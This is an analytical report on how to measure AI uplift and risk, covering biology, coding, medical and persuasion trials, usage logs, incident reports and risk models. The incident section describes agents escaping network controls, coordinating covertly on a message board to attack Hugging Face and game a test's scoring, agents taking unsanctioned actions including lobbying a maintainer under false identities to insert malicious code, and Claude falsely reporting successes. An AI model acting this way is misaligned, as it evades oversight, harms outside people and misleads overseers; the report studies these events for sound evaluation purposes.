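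Testing a model alone cannot show how much it helps the people who use it. A user has to ask for the right thing, recognise a good answer and act on it, and the benefit depends on what that person would have managed without the model. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly adds nothing for people who would have found the same answers with a search engine, while one that answers 40% correctly may help a great deal if its users would otherwise have got 5%.

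The word "uplift" can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that it implies an improvement, although a trial may find that a tool made people perform worse, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Readers of an uplift figure therefore need to check what it compares.

### Two biology studies with opposite headlines

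Two studies reported in February 2026 tested whether models help novices with biological work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found a large benefit on computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) found no significant benefit in a physical laboratory.

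| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Written questions and programming tasks | Hands-on laboratory tasks |
| People | 57 novices | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison | Ten people alternated between having models and not; 47 stayed in one condition | 77 people had models and the internet; 76 had only the internet |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
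| Main measure | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks | Completing all three core tasks |
| Without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With models | Just over 17% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and so is higher than the ratio of the success rates. A rise from 5% to just over 17% is about a 3.5-fold increase, which is still large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, while experts without AI scored 22.2%, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

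On most of the tests, models alone scored higher than novices using models. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. More than four in five novices tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that test online, so the novices' lead may not be real.

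The ten people who answered the written questions switched conditions in a fixed order instead of at random, which also weakens the comparison between conditions. Each served as their own control, which helps, but the results on those questions reflect the habits of only ten people.

#### Nine successes

Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biological work, ran the laboratory study. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. They had a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the models they used had no safety filters.

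Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 controls (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting success by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it. With five successes among the controls, the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant result at the 5% level on the trial's own statistical test.

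Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% in the control group (about 14 people) and 40.4% in the other group (about 31). Given the control group's actual success rate, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial does rule out the very large effect many experts expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 participants who had models. There were four, which is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without models and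 40% with them.

Most of those surveyed answered again after learning the result, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial could rule out a huge effect but not a doubling.

The group with models also did better on other measures in the same trial. In that group, 53 of 77 people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 42 of 76 without models, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned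 this analysis but added it because successes were so rare, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. The best guess is a modest benefit, but it is still possible that there was none.

### Why the results differ

Both studies used models from the same few months of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the difference. Today's models are much stronger, which limits how far either study's results apply to them.

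Part of the problem was that the models made mistakes, though a lack of hands-on skill also seems to have played a part. The participants' own views support the second explanation. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. But hands-on skill doesn't fully explain the results for separate tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on touch and sight. They often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, which is closer to a written question because it depends more on choosing the right fragments and chemicals.

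The results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate answers, while Hong and colleagues counted only people who finished three long tasks. Suppose a model raises the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of finishing all three then almost doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but in a group of 77 that means about ten successes instead of five, a difference that a trial of this size would probably miss. When Hong and colleagues counted steps instead, their results pointed the same way as Zhang and colleagues', but the effect was much smaller.

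Users' skill at questioning the models probably matters too, since novices with AI did worse than the models did alone. In the laboratory study, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Perhaps the models could not help much more, or people who were struggling asked more questions. Neither study varied how much training people got, so neither shows how much a practised user could gain.

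Another result in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that the control group's resources matter. On a long virology task, novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone had been given the scientific paper that described the method, so novices didn't need a model to find it. (The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.) Eight weeks in a laboratory may likewise have given the control group time to find good videos and written protocols.

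### Programmers who felt faster than they were

METR ran its first trial with programmers in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

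Randomly assigning tasks rather than people allowed a useful comparison with only 16 participants. It also mattered that the developers listed the tasks before the random assignment. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without more work getting done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split one job into several.

The measure was the time with AI divided by the time without it, minus one:

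| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. It is more certain that the developers misjudged the effect of AI, because they thought it had saved them 20% of their time and even the low end of the interval is a 2% increase. People's own estimates of their productivity are therefore weak evidence, including the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

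Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the other ten. The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Someone starting a new project, or working in an unfamiliar language, might have seen a very different result.

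#### Why METR had to change the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

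The trouble was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. This had already happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

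For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving across all ten is 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is only 7%.

METR made the problem worse by cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer also finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

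METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably put off even more of AI's keenest users, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but its trial provides only weak evidence of the size of that increase.

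### Patients with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues ran the randomised study mentioned earlier, in which people using language models identified medical conditions far less often than the models did alone. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three models, and the control group used whatever sources they liked.

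People using a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases. They did no better than the control group at this or at naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, a much smaller advantage over their users than they had at naming conditions.

Participants left out details that the models needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. This is direct evidence that patients and chatbots fail to exchange the facts that matter. The evidence is limited because the participants were acting out a written case and the models dated from 2024. A real patient can describe a pain that the script leaves out, and a newer chatbot might ask about it.

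Better design may close part of the gap. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that led people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more thorough, better suited to each patient, and about as safe. People who used the agents were also more likely to say they felt prepared. Everyone in the study had some form of AI, so the result does not show that AI is better than none. METR's first trial is also a reason to give little weight to people's feeling of being helped until someone measures what happened at the appointment.

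### Persuasion

The strongest results for AI come from a persuasion study by the University of Oxford, AISI and other institutions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders each try to change the minds of members of the public, rather than giving people an AI assistant. The study included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

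In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a randomly assigned persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
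| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

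The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it sent nearly 300 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits reduced the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. That is worrying, but the AI's advantage depends on people being willing to read 300 words at a time.

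In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable than this ratio, because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

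Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to stay in a conversation that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger's message that long. The study shows that AI can out-argue skilled people in writing, but a claim that it will swing an election also needs evidence about how many people it reaches and how often.

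### When the user is the bottleneck

Except in persuasion, people gained less from models than the models' scores suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' study and in the medical one, people did worse than the models they used. In the laboratory study and in METR's first trial, the benefit was smaller than experts had predicted. A user has to describe the problem, judge the answer and act on it, and can fail at each step.

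In the persuasion study, the AI did the whole job and the participant only had to read. Whether the AI does the task itself or advises a person is a better guide to risk than the average result across all the studies. A high benchmark score probably overstates how much an AI adviser helps a novice, but it may not overstate what the AI can do by itself. If so, the gap between what models can do and what people achieve with them should matter less as agents take over more of the work, though an agent that works on a computer still cannot handle cell cultures for a novice.

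*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that researchers reproduced the results of published papers faster with agents than by hand, and got past obstacles more easily. This is some evidence that agents help with such work, but the study had only five participants and 20 papers, and the participants were all co-authors of the study who knew when they were using AI.

### Limits of the method

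Small samples are the most common weakness. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, lists laboratory trials with eight and ten people. With five people in each group, even four successes with AI and one without would not be statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to AI about 10% of the time.

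Researchers disagree about whether these experiments should use statistical tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a pilot study, that they should give up on such tests and describe how AI changes what people do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims, 0.5% instead of 5%. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect would then require about 70% more participants. Description is clearly useful. From the laboratory trial's chat logs, researchers learned that models were giving people the wrong DNA sequences, which the success rates alone could not have shown. But a government deciding how worried to be also needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which only a large enough comparison can provide.

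Participants also know whether they have AI, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those without it may try less hard, or use it secretly. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory's control group admitted to using it occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Keeping a control group free of AI will get harder as more search engines and office programs include it.

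Skilled staff are harder to find than money for trials like these. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. The trial occupied four people for more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and the results came out six months after the last session.

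The co-author proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do with AI. If a trial gave a bad result, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. This would not work for a model that anyone can download.

It is also unclear whether such trials overstate or understate the danger. The laboratory provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks learning to use the models, or build better tools around them. The trial also covered only novices working alone. Testing whether AI helps trained teams develop something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

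## Usage data and incident reports

Controlled trials take months and involve few people, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and developers keep records of what they ask. These logs, along with workplace output data and incident reports, come from systems already in use, so nobody has to guess whether a test resembles real life. But these records weren't designed to measure capability or risk, and each kind leaves out something important.

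### How Clio works

Anthropic's staff could not read millions of private conversations even if users agreed to it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which Claude does the reading:

1. Claude notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. A program converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups.
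3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary without private information.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still reveals something private.
6. The system arranges thousands of groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations often shift between topics, so accuracy on them may be lower. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a method for extracting private information from this kind of summary.

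Clio's main advantage over a benchmark is that it can reveal uses nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with Claude, and banned the accounts. The pattern across accounts looked suspicious even though no single conversation did.

The privacy rules also hide rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In a sample of a million, this minimum would hide any use making up less than 0.005% of conversations. A few people seeking help with a weapon would fall well below this, so published summaries are much better evidence about common uses than about rare and dangerous ones.

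### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ChatGPT and covers the consumer product from November 2022 to July 2025. It found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a small share. Like Clio, the study used automated classification, which it applied to what OpenAI describes as 1.5 million conversations.

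Claude's usage looks quite different. Coding was the top use of Claude.ai in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A claim about what "people use AI for" can therefore be true of only some products. The users differ too. Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports that adults under 26 send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, so the logs provide less information about older people, who have more medical problems to ask about.

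In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

The same edition shows how much the product affects how people work with a model. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds in Claude's chat window or in Cowork, its agent for office work, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code users tend to choose stronger models, which could explain part of the difference, but a gap in how much people delegated remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

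### What logs leave out

A log records that Claude produced a report, but not whether the report was right, whether anyone used it, or whether it made a difference. A usage study would have counted the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide as someone who got an answer to a question about diet.

Anthropic has tried to estimate how often Claude succeeds at tasks by asking it to judge anonymised transcripts. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes results from November 2025. For requests through the API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software, Claude judged that it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and 45% of those that would take over five hours. The estimated success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, it would fall to 50% only for tasks of about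 19 hours, which Anthropic attributes to users correcting Claude.

These figures are much weaker evidence than the METR time horizons they resemble. Claude estimated both whether a task succeeded and how long it would have taken a human, and it could not see what happened after the conversation ended. Users also choose which tasks to bring. If they learn to avoid tasks that Claude fails at, its success rate will rise even though the model has not changed.

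Small changes in assumptions have large effects when analysts turn such data into forecasts. Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. It lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to allow for failed tasks, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 to allow for essential work that AI cannot speed up.

How often people use AI for a task is also a poor guide to how much the task matters. Anthropic's November 2026 study of how researchers use Claude examined 207,049 sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, although scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

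Surveys can fill some of these gaps, but they add their own bias. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic also left out infrequent users, so people who tried Claude and gave up on it are largely missing.

### More code, but not as many more releases

Workplace records are closer to real effects because they show what people produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and found that the developers reached 2.09 times their earlier number.

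He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. The gains began when each developer started using AI, rather than when the company announced the target, and output took about nine months to double. Developers were also active on about one more day a month, an increase of only 8%. These checks make it unlikely that the gain came only from a change in how work was counted, but they do not show that the extra code was valuable. Without records of reported bugs, He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

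Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. MIT Sloan's summary, published in September, gives the figures for projects and releases:

| What the researchers counted | Change with AI | Study |
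|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at one company | +109% | He and colleagues |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | Up to +180% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Projects | +50% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Releases | +30% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Total use of apps in four marketplaces | No increase | Demirer and colleagues |

The results differ partly because the units do. A release may contain one commit or a thousand, and a company's internal changes may never become a separate product. But Demirer and colleagues think the main cause is that people still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard economic formula with equal weights, that value gives

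output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is the human one, and both start at 1. If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but they show how a very large gain in coding can lead to a modest gain in finished software.

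Review is one of the steps people still do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the median gap in review rate between these and pull requests with signs of AI was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

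Anthropic has the same bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. A company can respond by reviewing less, which raises its output figures but also lets more mistakes through. A rise in output is therefore weak evidence of a rise in useful work. METR timed whole tasks in its randomised trials for much the same reason.

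### What one incident can prove

One confirmed case proves that something can happen, even after a long series of failed tests, but does not show how often it will. Three reports from 2025 and 2026 each revealed something that earlier tests had missed, although the evidence is better for some than for others.

#### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether models could solve hacking exercises, whereas this report described a real operation. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had, so the attackers had to check its work. Automatic scoring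 tends to hide this weakness.

Outside security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others confirm the attack or look for it on their own networks. Some critics doubted the 80–90% figure, or thought existing tools could have carried out much of the attack. Others suspected the company of advertising how powerful its product was. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

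Most of these doubts are about how much the AI did, not whether someone misused Claude. Later incidents make it more plausible that agents can do this kind of work, but they cannot confirm a percentage that only Anthropic could calculate.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

The evidence for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, is much stronger, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

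Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. By sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, the agents achieved things that none could have done alone. Tests that score each agent separately cannot measure this kind of ability.

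The intrusion also revealed a propensity to look for ways to cheat instead of giving up, as many of the agents did when faults in the test made their tasks impossible. OpenAI had never seen a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway, while others refused.

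Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the program would check how they had got them. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed this motive. Earlier accounts were incomplete. Fortune (2026), for example, described the agents in July as looking for answers to the test.

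None of this gives a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. But they influenced one another, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. That is OpenAI's own figure, and even a small rate can matter when millions of people use a product.

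#### Nineteen actions on the live internet

Later the same month, AISI found that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to lobby the person in charge, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

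Simulated network attacks can show how far an agent gets, but they include no real people it could deceive. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and nobody had told it to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of AISI's test environment. The institute had given them internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters.

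Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even the 8% figure for Mythos 5 does not estimate how often it would behave like this for a customer, so multiplying it by the number of people using AI agents would not give a meaningful total. The task was hard, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes led agents to believe that they could not solve it within the rules, though some went beyond the rules even with correct instructions. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also could not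 establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Who reports and what goes unreported

Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, AISI disclosed its own failed test, and Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

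OpenAI could have acted much earlier. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signals the company missed. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim would have had reason to report anything.

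Disclosures can also prompt other disclosures. On 4 August, AISI and a second testing organisation both reported incidents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Such a cluster of reports may mean that incidents have become more common, or that people have started looking through old records.

Outside investigators depend on the cooperation of the company they are investigating. OpenAI agreed on the questions with METR and Redwood, decided which dates they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The copy published by Redwood Research lists what they did not examine, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they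 relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and caught it making mistakes.

METR has proposed fuller investigations that would also look for causes in a model's training and check whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder notes that these could take weeks or months. They would still cover only incidents that somebody had noticed. Developers have no logs of what freely downloadable models do on people's own computers. Companies may not disclose near misses, and people who follow bad medical advice may never connect it with their illness.

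### Incident databases

Public databases have many of the same gaps. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies mainly on news articles that people submit and editors review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both are useful for finding examples and seeing which kinds of harm recur, but they over-represent events that journalists find interesting, especially in countries and languages with a large press.

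The number of incidents reported per year depends on what the editors count as one incident. The AISI case could be counted as one security incident, ten runs or nineteen actions, and the Hugging Face intrusion as one attack or the work of 700 agents. Yearly counts also need to be compared with the amount of use. If incidents rise by half while use doubles, a graph of incidents per year will go up even though the number per use has fallen by a quarter.

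Compulsory reporting could fill some of the gaps. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The reports are confidential, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027. The summaries may reveal incidents that journalists missed, but without details of the models and safeguards involved, outside researchers will struggle to judge any particular system from them.

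## From a capability finding to a judgement of risk

An incident or a test result can show what a model did in one setting. A judgement of risk also depends on who would want to misuse that ability, whether they could get the model, how often they would try, what would stop them, and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. A risk model lays out these steps in order and gives an estimate for each.

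### A worked example: invoice fraud

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build a numerical risk model. Analysts pick a specific scenario and estimate the number of attacks, the chance that each tactic works and the damage from each success. They start with attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how far evidence such as a benchmark score should change each estimate. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every input from the range the experts find plausible, which gives a spread of possible outcomes.

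*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and distinguishes three ways AI may help attackers. They may succeed more often, launch more attacks, or take on richer and better-defended victims.

Suppose criminals email companies, pretend to be a supplier, and ask them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The figures below are invented.

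| Step | Input | Without AI | With AI | Range tried | Yearly loss added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chance that an email fools an employee | 2% | 3% | 2% to 4% | $24m to $56m |
| Actor | Criminal groups | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | $20m to $80m |
| Access | Share of groups with a model that will help them | None | 40% | 20% to 60% | $20m to $60m |
| Attempt | Emails per group per year | 500 | 2,000 | 500 to 5,000 | $4m to $112m |
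| Defences | Chance that the payment gets past later checks | 20% | 20% | 5% to 40% | $10m to $80m |
| Harm | Loss per payment | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 | $20m to $80m |

Without AI, the yearly loss is 1,000 × 500 × 2% × 20% × $10,000, or $20 million. With AI, the 400 groups that have a model take $48 million and the other 600 take $12 million, so AI adds $40 million. The last column shows how that $40 million changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay the same. Where a range applies only to groups with a model, the figures for the other groups do not change.

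The number of emails affects the answer most, and no test of a model measures it. It depends on how far criminals automate their work and how much mail the email providers block. Capability affects the answer least, though it is the input that benchmarks could best help estimate. Even if the AI's emails were no more convincing than the criminals' own, AI would still add $24 million because criminals would send more emails. Other ranges would rank the inputs differently, which is a reason to publish the ranges with the result.

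Defenders also react. If the flood of emails led companies to phone suppliers before changing any bank details, and the chance of getting past the checks fell from 20% to 5%, the total loss would be $15 million, less than before the criminals had AI.

The estimate varies widely because several inputs are uncertain. AI adds nothing if every input is at the low end of its range, and about $1.8 billion if every input is at the high end. The experts could also easily be wrong when they estimate an input from a test score. The forecasters made much the same kind of estimate when they overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial.

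### Thresholds as a shortcut

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly avoid this arithmetic by using capability thresholds. A company names in advance an ability that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways of checking:

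- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. It is cheap, but it cannot clear a model that is stronger than all its predecessors.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts believe is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation has people or agents carry out a long stretch of the attack in a harmless form.

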